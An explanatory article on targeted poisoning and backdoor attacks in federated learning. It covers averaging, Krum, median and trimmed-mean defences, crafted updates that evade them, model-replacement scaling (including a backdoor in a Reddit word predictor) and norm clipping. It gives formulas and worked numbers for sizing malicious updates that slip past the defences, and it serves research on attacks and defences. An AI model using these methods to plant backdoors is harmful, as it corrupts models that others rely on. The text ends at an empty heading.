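# Targeted poisoning and backdoors in federated learning, and whether last-layer signals can detect them

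## How does federated learning work, and why are random updates the easy case?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, or clients, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the result to a central server, which merges the copies. The method came out of Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. Its uses now include credit risk assessment, predictive text and speech recognition, according to Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*

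The server never sees the data, so it cannot check that a client trained honestly, or trained at all. An attacker who controls a client can wreck the shared model. In targeted poisoning, the attacker instead plants one chosen error and leaves the rest of the model working. If the error appears only on inputs that contain a certain pattern, called the trigger, the attack is a backdoor. Some defences try to detect these clients by examining the last layer of the network each client sends back, the small part that assigns classes. However, many experiments test defences against a much cruder attacker that sends random numbers.

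### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their algorithm federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples by ordinary gradient descent, usually for a few passes over the data.
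3. The client returns its trained model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving each client a weight equal to its share of the $n$ examples held by the clients in the round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

It is often easier to work with the update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the difference between the model a client returns and the one it received. Because the averaging weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$.

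Suppose three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples are training a model in which one parameter is 0.50. The clients return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80 for that parameter. The server weights each value by the client's share of the examples and computes 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.56. The updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.30, and adding their weighted sum, +0.06, to 0.50 also gives 0.56. The server does this for every parameter at once.

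Whether averaging neural networks works can depend on where their training started. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit recognisers gave a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either original model. In a federated round, every client starts from the same $w_t$, so the updates are all displacements from one point, and the server can sensibly compare them as well as add them.

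### The classifier, uneven data and the measures

The models in question are mostly classifiers. All layers before the last form the feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers $h$. The last layer holds one row of weights $a_c$ and one bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes a score $z_c = a_c \cdot h + b_c$. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

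$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In one of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the last layer maps 512 features to ten class scores. That layer has 5,130 of the network's 1,663,370 parameters, or about 0.3%.

Honest clients rarely hold the same mixture of classes. This label skew is a common form of non-IID data (data that are not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues created an extreme case by sorting MNIST by digit, cutting it into 200 pieces and giving each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients had only two digits. With evenly mixed data, one of their networks reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds. With the two-digit split and the same training settings, it took 229 rounds.

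Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. An attack can achieve a high ASR without lowering main-task accuracy, so a server that monitors only accuracy can miss it. Fang and colleagues ran a backdoor attack against plain averaging on smartphone recordings of human activity. The error on ordinary inputs was 5%, the same as without an attack, but 91% of the attacked inputs received the attacker's label.

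Evaluating a detector also requires its false positive rate, the share of honest clients it flags as malicious. If it flags 8 of 80 honest clients, the rate is 10%. Fang and colleagues report error and ASR but no false positive rate, which is reasonable for a rule that merges updates. The omission would be serious for a detector that expels clients, because a client with data for only two digits is unusual without being malicious.

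### What a Byzantine client may do

A participant that may send anything at all is usually called Byzantine. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which compared unreliable computers to generals who must agree on a decision although some of them may be traitors.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to gradient descent spread over many machines, which send gradients rather than the trained models that FedAvg clients send. A Byzantine worker in this setting can submit any vector and collude with others. It knows the whole system, including the server's merging rule and every other worker's vector. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of Byzantine behavior, alongside deliberate attack.

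Against such a participant, averaging has no defence. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can make any fixed weighted sum come out as any vector $U$ it likes. If its weight is $\lambda_n$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and everyone else's contribution cancels. In the example above, let the client with 100 examples want the parameter to be exactly 0. The other two contribute 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, so it returns −4.8, and with its weight of 0.1 the total is 0.

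Experiments often replace this all-knowing adversary with clients that send random noise. In Fang and colleagues' "Gaussian attack", each malicious client sends a vector drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 200. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) uses standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 200. Noise was never the only test. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) credits Krum, an early defence, with resisting "omniscient" workers as well as "Gaussian" ones. But noise is a convenient test, and passing it is only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

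### Why noise is easy to spot

Suppose a model has $d$ = 537,610 parameters, between the sizes of the two MNIST networks that McMahan and colleagues used, and a client sends independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ = 0.01 in every parameter. The squared length of the update is a sum of $d$ terms that average $\sigma^2$ each, so the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ = 0.01 × 733 ≈ 7.3. With so many terms, the sum hardly varies, so the length changes by only about 0.007 from one draw to the next.

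Direction makes the noise even easier to detect. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Between random noise and any fixed direction, it averages 0 with a spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$ ≈ 0.0014, where $d$, the number of dimensions, is about half a million. Two random vectors with this many dimensions almost never point roughly the same way, although they often do in three dimensions.

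Honest updates usually point in a partly shared direction because the clients start from the same model and learn the same task. Label skew makes the updates less similar, but even slight similarity is enough to distinguish them from noise. An honest update with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to the average of the others is more than 35 standard deviations from what noise would produce.

An attacker can shrink the noise until its length looks normal, but this also removes most of the harm. If honest updates have length 1, the noise matches them at a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.0014 per parameter. The cosine stays near 0 because it doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Suppose 20 clients out of 100 send such noise, and honest updates have a cosine of 0.3 with one another (an invented figure). In an equally weighted average, the noise adds a vector of length about 0.04, compared with about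 0.44 from the honest clients, and its direction changes in the next round.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

The classic defences use this geometry without inferring any client's intent. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat a natural first rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One client sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the vectors away from the honest group. The other sends exactly that average, which the rule then picks because it has the smallest total squared distance.

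Their remedy is Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, each update gets a score that counts only its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The proof requires $2f+2 < n$ and honest gradients that do not scatter too widely around the true one. If two of ten clients send the noise of length 7.3 and the other eight send the same invented honest updates as before, each score covers six neighbours. An honest client scores 6 × 1.4 = 8.4, while a noise client scores about 6 × 54.8 ≈ 329. Even the quiet noise of length 1 scores about 12, so the server would not select it either.

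Krum keeps one update and discards the useful information in the others. MultiKrum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners have long preferred it, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust. The paper measures a rule by the worst possible squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, its bounds put this ratio between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with $m$ = 80, and between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum. No rule can get below 0.33. Label skew increases the variance of the honest updates, so the guarantee allows a larger error when there is more skew.

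The other two rules take one parameter at a time and rank the clients' values for it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the values from each end and averages the rest. If five clients send 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and 9.40 for a parameter, the mean is 1.96, the median is 0.11, and the trimmed mean with one value cut from each end is 0.113. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean needs an upper bound on the share of malicious clients in advance.

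Fang and colleagues tested these rules with 100 clients, 20 of which sent noise with a variance of 200. In a model with 537,610 parameters, such an update would have a length above 10,000. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing, also with ten classes.

| Test error | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, noise | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
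| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

On MNIST, the noise reduced plain averaging to guesswork but did not hurt the trimmed mean. This is as expected, because about ten of the noise values land at each end of the sorted list and the trimmed mean cuts twenty from each end. The median did worse than the trimmed mean, but its model was still usable. On Fashion-MNIST, the same noise barely hurt even plain averaging, so a test with random updates may not show any need for a defense. Updates crafted to mislead a particular rule are harder to defend against, and one such attack raised the trimmed mean's error on MNIST from 0.06 to 0.27.

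### What changes when the attacker trains

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that a harmful update lies far from the honest ones, in distance or in rank. This assumption holds for large noise. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* found that Krum performed best against noise among the rules it compared, but that its accuracy was increasingly threatened when Byzantine workers pretended to be correct ones.

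A poisoned update can look much like an honest one because it comes from real training on altered data. Yin and colleagues tested a crude version of this attack. On 2 of 40 machines, they replaced every digit label $y$ with $9-y$ and let the machines compute their gradients as usual. The resulting gradients had moderate values, but the accuracy of a simple classifier still fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging. Using the median instead kept accuracy at 87.2%, and the trimmed mean kept it at 86.9%.

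Those machines had every label wrong, but an attacker who wants one specific error can leave most of the data unchanged. A gradient is an average over examples, so if a client poisons a share $p$ of its examples, its first training step is $(1-p)$ times the step from clean data plus $p$ times the step from poisoned data. If the two steps are equally long and at right angles, and $p$ is 0.2, the cosine between the client's step and a fully clean one is $0.8/\sqrt{0.8^2+0.2^2}$, or about 0.97, whereas noise would give 0.00. The steps of two honest clients with different mixtures of digits can easily have a lower cosine than 0.97.

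## What kinds of attack go beyond random updates?

An attacker can avoid the geometric pattern that exposes random updates by training on altered data or by computing a harmful update directly from honest clients' updates. Published attacks are easiest to compare by goal, means, timing, coordination and the attacker's knowledge.

### Goal, means, timing, coordination and knowledge

An attacker may aim for general damage (an "untargeted" attack), an error on a chosen class or input, or a backdoor. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic from artificial backdoors. A semantic backdoor responds to something that can occur in an ordinary photograph, such as stripes behind a car, while an artificial backdoor needs a pattern that someone adds to the input.

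An attacker can tamper with the client's data or with the update itself. If the attacker can change only the data, the training software still computes the update, which limits the harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*, *y*), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training example can produce a gradient of 50. An attacker who has broken into the device can send 50 anyway, but breaking in is much harder than feeding a device bad data.

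An attacker may poison a client's data once, before training starts, but the effect may then fade. The attacker can instead compute a new harmful update every round, which requires access to the current global model. Some backdoor attacks need only one round.

A malicious client can act alone or collude with others, pooling data and often sending identical updates. Clients may also be fake, meaning accounts the attacker registered with no real user behind them. A fake client has no honest data, but the server sends it the global model whenever it is chosen. The difference between two successive global models shows the direction of the honest clients' updates, so even a fake client can send updates in the opposite direction. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave this threat aside, arguing that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before its aggregation rules.

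Attackers differ in how much they know about the other clients' updates and the server's defence. Some know neither. Others see all the honest updates, or estimate them from the clean data on the clients they control. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs its update to evade it.

### Label flipping and backdoors

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes three versions. The attacker can pick new labels at random, reverse the order of the classes (as Yin and colleagues did by replacing $y$ with $9-y$), or, in the only targeted version, give one class the label of another.

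Suppose an attacker controls a client that has photographs of road signs. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker relabels the stop signs as speed-limit signs. If the attack works, the shared model misreads stop signs in general, and anyone who tests it on ordinary stop signs will notice. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a yellow sticker to some of the stop signs and relabels only those. The model then reads ordinary stop signs correctly and misreads the ones with stickers.

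Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Averaged over the defences, the ASR was 9% for targeted label flipping and 74% for BadNets, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger. Main-task accuracy was about 70% in both cases, close to the 71% without an attack. One likely reason for the gap in ASR is that honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the flipped class, which counteract the false labels in every round, but no pictures with the trigger.

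### Crafted updates that cause general damage

Some untargeted attacks need no poisoned data at all. The malicious clients estimate the average honest update $\bar\Delta$ and send a displaced version of it:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar\Delta + \gamma\, p$$

Here $p$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ sets how far the update moves in that direction. A larger $\gamma$ does more harm if the server accepts the update, but makes the update easier to reject. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses this form for two well-known attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation.

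*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that keeps every parameter within the range of honest values. For each parameter, the attacker measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values and shifts their average by $z$ standard deviations. If the honest values average 0.10 with $\sigma$ = 0.04, all malicious clients send $0.10 + 0.04z$. The attacker wants the largest $z$ that still leaves a few honest values further out, because the malicious value can then become the median.

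With 24 malicious clients out of 50, the attacker needs two honest clients to lie further from the mean than its own updates, to make a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues therefore set $z$ = 1.75, the point below which 48/50, or 96%, of a normal distribution lies. This looks slightly too large, because only 26 clients are honest and on average only one of them will lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues print a formula based only on the honest clients, which gives about 1.43. On average, two honest clients exceed that value.

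The same update can also defeat Krum. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, $z$ is 1, and the honest values vary independently. In units of $\sigma^2 d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, the squared distance is about 2 between two honest updates and $1+z^2$, also 2, between a malicious update and an honest one. The malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is 0. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores about 38 × 2 = 76. Nine of a malicious update's neighbours are copies of itself, so it scores about 29 × 2 = 58 and Krum selects it.

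Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious. Their small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Relative to that level, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 52% under Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. It fell by only 28% under plain averaging, because the honest clients diluted the shift.

The attacker can estimate the average and spread of the honest updates from the clean data on the malicious clients, without seeing the updates themselves. This depends on all clients drawing their data from the same distribution. Label skew makes the estimate less reliable, but it also widens the spread of honest updates, which gives the attacker more room to hide. Baruch and colleagues also hid a backdoor by keeping its parameters within the permitted range.

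**Inner-product manipulation.** In *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), every malicious client sends $-\varepsilon\bar\Delta$, the honest average reversed and rescaled. The attack aims to give the server's aggregated update a negative inner product with the true direction of improvement, so that applying it makes the model worse. The proofs behind Krum and the median bound the distance between the aggregated update and the honest average. But near the end of training the honest average is close to zero, so a vector can be near it and still point the opposite way.

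Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.50, which average 0.22, and three malicious clients each send −0.1. Krum selects the update with the lowest score. Each malicious update scores 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1 and the parameter moves the wrong way. Attackers need larger negative values to defeat the median. If three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −2 and −4, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is +0.1.

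In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 malicious workers broke Krum and 12 broke the median, nearly half the workers in each case. Krum had passed an earlier test by Blanchard and colleagues, in which the attacker also sent a reversed vector, because that vector was very long. Krum rejects long vectors but can accept short ones. A server that compares directions could detect this update more easily, because the cosine between the update and the honest average is −1.

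*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by Fang with other co-authors, tailors the malicious update to the server's aggregation rule. Against Krum, the colluding clients work out whether each parameter would normally rise or fall, then move every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the opposite direction. They run Krum themselves to look for a $\lambda$ that does harm and still gets the crafted update selected. If the search fails, they add more crafted updates close to the first one. An attacker who doesn't know the rule has to guess it.

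Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) instead searches for the largest $\gamma$ that the rule will accept, and tries several harmful directions $p$. For an unknown rule, it offers two substitutes. In Min-Max, the crafted update may lie no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

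Min-Sum applies the same idea to the sum of squared distances, which must not exceed the largest such sum for an honest client.

The distance limit in Min-Max still allows an attacker to submit an update that points opposite to the honest average. Take 80 honest updates of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 between any two. Their average has length 0.56, and the squared distance between any two of them is 1.4. If $p$ points directly away from the average, $\gamma$ can be as large as 0.84. The crafted update then has length 0.28 and points opposite to the honest average, but it is no further from any honest update than honest updates are from one another. Adding 20 such clients would shorten the step under plain averaging by about 30%.

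Shejwalkar and colleagues later used an attack they call projected gradient ascent. They trained the model to increase its error on clean data, scaled the update to the average length of honest updates, and then fitted it to the aggregation rule. In the mimic attack, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, the malicious clients all copy one honest client. This gives that client's data too much influence, even though each copied update comes from honest training.

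### The attacks compared

The table also includes two elaborate backdoor attacks. In model replacement, the attacker enlarges a backdoored update until it outweighs the others. In a distributed backdoor, several clients each train on a different part of the trigger.

| Attack | Goal | Means | Timing | Coordination | Knowledge used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | General damage | Update | Every round | Not needed | None |
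| Label flipping | General damage or chosen class | Data | Data altered once | Not needed | None |
| A Little Is Enough | General damage; can hide a backdoor | Update | Every round | Collusion | Estimated average and spread of honest updates |
| Inner-product manipulation | General damage | Update | Every round | Collusion | Honest updates |
| Local model poisoning (2020) | General damage | Update | Every round | Collusion | Attackers' own clean updates; the rule or a guess |
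| Min-Max, Min-Sum | General damage | Update | Every round | Collusion | Honest updates |
| Projected gradient ascent | General damage | Update | Every round | Collusion | Global model, some clean data, the rule |
| Mimic | General damage | Update | Every round | Collusion | An honest client's update |
| BadNets | Backdoor | Data | Data altered once | Not needed | None |
| Distributed backdoor | Backdoor | Data and update | One or many rounds | Several clients share a trigger | Global model |
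| Model replacement | Backdoor | Data and update | One round can suffice | One client can suffice | Global model; estimate of the scaling needed |

More sophisticated attacks don't always do more damage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged across defences was 71% without an attack and 50% under random noise. The 2020 local model poisoning attack reduced it to 51%, but Min-Max only to 66% and A Little Is Enough only to 70%. On MNIST, A Little Is Enough reduced accuracy to 58%, compared with 67% for noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's weak CIFAR-10 result to its formula for $z$, which gave too small a shift. The averages include defences that offer little protection against large outliers, so they understate the advantage of a crafted update against a server that filters well.

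### How many clients can an attacker control?

Many of these results depend on a large share of clients being malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier papers on untargeted attacks typically assumed a share of 20% to 50%. In a phone app with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a huge network of hijacked devices, or compromise a popular app. Someone with that much access could steal passwords or commit advertising fraud instead.

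One paper proposed ceilings of 0.1% on the share of clients with poisoned data and 0.01% on the share whose updates the attacker controls. In an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost an attacker $2.5 million at $25 each.

Such small shares matter because the server picks only a few clients per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. At 20%, an average round includes ten. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much accuracy plain averaging loses at its proposed ceilings. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the introduction reports losses of 2 percentage points from poisoned data and 10 from altered updates, while the results section gives about 5 and 2. The evidence for simple defences is clearer, since the loss stayed below one point in most tests when the server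 limited the length of each update, even with 1% of clients malicious.

These experiments covered only untargeted attacks, so they don't show that a backdoor would fail at the same percentages of compromised clients. The percentages also apply to networks of phones. When hospitals or banks train together, there may be no more than 100 clients, all taking part in every round, and one compromised hospital out of ten is 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought an attacker was unlikely to gain control over updates in that setting, because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. They also found that poisoned data had no effect there, even under plain averaging.

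Later researchers have mostly assumed the stronger attacker. Fang and colleagues assume only that most clients are honest. Their attacker controls fake or compromised clients and knows both the aggregation rule and every client's update. They call this a worst case but a realistic one, since a server may publish its rule and an attacker may eavesdrop on the connections. Encrypted uploads would weaken the eavesdropping argument. Zhang and colleagues object that the 2021 study's focus on small malicious groups leaves the effect of larger ones unclear, although that study did include tests with 10% malicious clients. In their own benchmark, every client takes part in every round, which removes the protection of random selection.

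*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many malicious clients a prediction can withstand, instead of assuming what share of clients is malicious. It divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model in each group and lets the models vote. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so a vote of 16 to 4 for the right answer withstands five malicious clients. The malicious clients may be fake clients or compromised real ones, and they may collude.

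Nakada and colleagues treat backdoors as the main threat because they consider untargeted attacks relatively easy to notice from the loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues had argued that a small loss can go unnoticed for a long time, since a provider whose model reaches 82% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible. They disagree largely about the size of the loss and whether the provider knows what accuracy to expect.

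## How does a malicious client insert a targeted error or a backdoor?

An attacker who controls one client among many must first overcome the averaging. If 100 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, each contributes a hundredth of the result, and the other 99 keep training the model to give correct answers. In 2018, two research groups published much the same solution, making the malicious update so large that it still has its intended effect after averaging. Much of the later work consists of defences against this method and ways around those defences.

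### Boosting one wrong answer

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) had an attacker try to make the shared model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This is targeted poisoning without a trigger, because the attacker doesn't alter the picture. Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained on Fashion-MNIST and took part in every round.

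Poisoned data alone didn't teach the shared model the error, even when Bhagoji and colleagues added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labeled "sneaker", to the malicious client's training set. About 50 poisoned samples can be enough when a single party trains a model on its own, but here the server multiplied the malicious client's update by a tenth, and the nine honest updates outweighed it.

The attacker therefore trained on the false label and multiplied the resulting update by ten before returning it. The shared model soon gave the wrong class a probability of 0.63, which rose to 0.93 and then 0.99 over the next two rounds. The model still became accurate on other pictures.

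A boosted update is easy to catch. The server can test each update by adding it alone to the global model, and the boosted update made the model far less accurate on ordinary pictures. The server can also check how far each update is from the others. To pass both checks, the malicious client also trained on its ordinary data, kept its update close to the honest clients' average update from the previous round, and boosted only the part that came from the false label. When the server allowed an accuracy gap of 10 percentage points, this client passed in 10 of 15 rounds.

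A version that alternated between the false label and the camouflage passed in almost every round, and the distances between its updates and the other clients' updates overlapped with the distances between honest clients' updates. The camouflage slowed the attack. In the round when plain boosting reached 0.93, the alternating version had reached only 0.34, though it reached 0.88 one round later.

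Robust aggregation rules didn't stop the attack either. Krum applies a single update at full strength, so the attacker needs less boosting. Krum selected the update from the alternating version of the attack, boosted by a factor of two, in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the coordinate-wise median, even an unboosted update led the model to assign the wrong label a probability close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, since the malicious client took part in every round and made up a tenth of the group.

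### Replacing the whole model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe a more ambitious attack. The attacker trains a complete model that does the ordinary task well but contains a backdoor, then tries to make the server adopt it. Their preprint came out four months before the sandal experiment, and they regard the boosting attack as a modification of their own, but Bhagoji and colleagues describe the two as independent.

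The size of the update follows from the averaging rule. Let the attacker be client $m$ and let $w^*$ be the backdoored model. If the next global model is to equal $w^*$, then

$$w^* = w_t + \frac{n_m}{n}\Delta_m + \sum_{k \ne m} \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$$

and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{n_m}\Big[(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{k \ne m} \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k\Big] \approx \frac{n}{n_m}(w^* - w_t)$$

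The exact formula, which Blanchard and colleagues used, requires the other clients' updates, which this attacker can't see. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop the sum over the honest clients because their updates largely cancel once the model has nearly converged. The attacker then only has to scale its own update by $n/n_m$, the inverse of its weight in the average.

With 100 equal clients, the factor is 100. If the backdoored model $w^*$ lies at distance 1 from the global model, the attacker sends an update of length 100. The server divides it by 100, and the global model moves the full distance to $w^*$. Honest updates also move the model. If they have length 1 and still have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, as in the earlier examples, they shift the result by a further 0.55. The attack therefore works best late in training, when honest updates come closer to canceling out.

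On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round, the backdoor made the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. A single malicious update raised the ASR to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy, whereas training on poisoned data without scaling the update failed. The scaling factor was again 100, because the server divided the sum of the updates by the total number of clients, even though only ten took part in each round.

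The second test used a word predictor with 83,293 Reddit users as clients. The attacker wanted it to complete, for example, "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Controlling 0.01% of the users, or about eight, was enough for a mean ASR of 50%. An attacker using only poisoned data needed far more users, but the paper's figures conflict. The introduction gives 400 users, while the results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000.

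Later tests showed that an attacker with several clients and more time can succeed without scaling. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave four of 100 clients poisoned data and let them return unscaled updates. The ASR reached at least 80% in 57 of 60 models, although on CIFAR-10 the malicious clients made three times as many passes over their data as the honest ones. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling malicious models by 5 and 10 raised the ASR only slightly and lowered accuracy. The early finding that data poisoning fails therefore holds for a lone client or a brief attack, and a server can't detect every backdoor by looking for huge updates.

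### Clipping and noise

The obvious defence is to limit the length of every update. In norm clipping, the server chooses a bound $M$ and shortens any longer update to that length:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1, \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)}$$

With a bound of 1, the update of length 100 in the example above shrinks to length 1. After averaging, it moves the global model by 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker needed. The server doesn't have to decide which clients are malicious, and honest updates within the bound are unchanged.

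Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping with added noise on the word predictor, using 1,000 clients per round. Their attacker knew the clipping bound and scaled its updates to fit. The backdoor still worked when at least 5% of the clients in a round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. They also argued against any defence that inspects clients one by one, because many systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

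Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic about clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). Their clients were 3,383 people who had each written about 100 digits, and 30 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by certain writers as 1s. Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which would counteract the attack, whereas in the car experiments only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature.

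In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. The malicious client knew the bound on update length and trained so that its update stayed within it. With one such client in every round, a bound of 5 did not stop the attack, but a bound of 3 did, with almost no effect on the main task. Adding slight random noise to the model made the looser bound more effective. Adding noise comes from differential privacy, which uses it to hide individual contributions, but Sun and colleagues added much less noise than privacy would require.

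They also found that the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. A crude model shows why the frequency of attacks matters when the server clips updates. If the server clips each update to a bound of 3 and averages the updates from 30 clients, one attacker can move the global model by at most 0.1 per round. If honest training also undoes a tenth of the accumulated shift each round (an invented rate), an attacker who takes part in every round can build up a shift of 1.0. One who takes part in every tenth round never gets past about 0.15, because most of each contribution has gone before the next one arrives.

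### Rare inputs and later tests of clipping

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) based their attack on edge cases, inputs from the tail of the data distribution that honest clients hardly ever have. For a model trained on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues give the example of digits from ARDIS, a collection of historical handwriting that is more varied and noisier. If the attacker teaches the model to misread such digits, few honest clients have examples that would correct the error, and ordinary test images don't reveal it.

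The malicious client trains by projected gradient descent, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Whenever its model moves too far from the global model, the client pulls it back to the permitted distance. The backdoor therefore develops within the bound, and clipping leaves the update unchanged. A second version of the attack also applies the scaling factor from model replacement. Restricting the backdoor to rare inputs makes it durable but also limits the damage, because the model still handles common inputs correctly.

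Clipping has done worse in more recent tests. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker one of 20 clients on CIFAR-10. The client knew the clipping bound and scaled its update to exactly that length. The ASR was 90%, compared with 99.6% without any defence, and accuracy on ordinary images was 88%. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that one such client can defeat any bound loose enough for the model to learn properly.

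This conflicts with the result for a bound of 3, where the malicious share was only slightly smaller (one client in 30). The choice of task explains at least part of the conflict. Lian and colleagues tested clipping with slight noise against four malicious clients out of 100, all using the same small pattern as a trigger. The ASR was 0.4% on MNIST, 66% on Fashion-MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. The 2019 experiment used handwritten digits, so its success may not carry over to harder images.

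Sun and colleagues considered it an open problem to enforce a clipping bound efficiently when encryption hides the individual updates. Clipping has since become more practical because, according to Fenaux and colleagues, clients can now use cryptographic proofs to show efficiently that they have kept to the bound.

### Splitting the trigger among several clients

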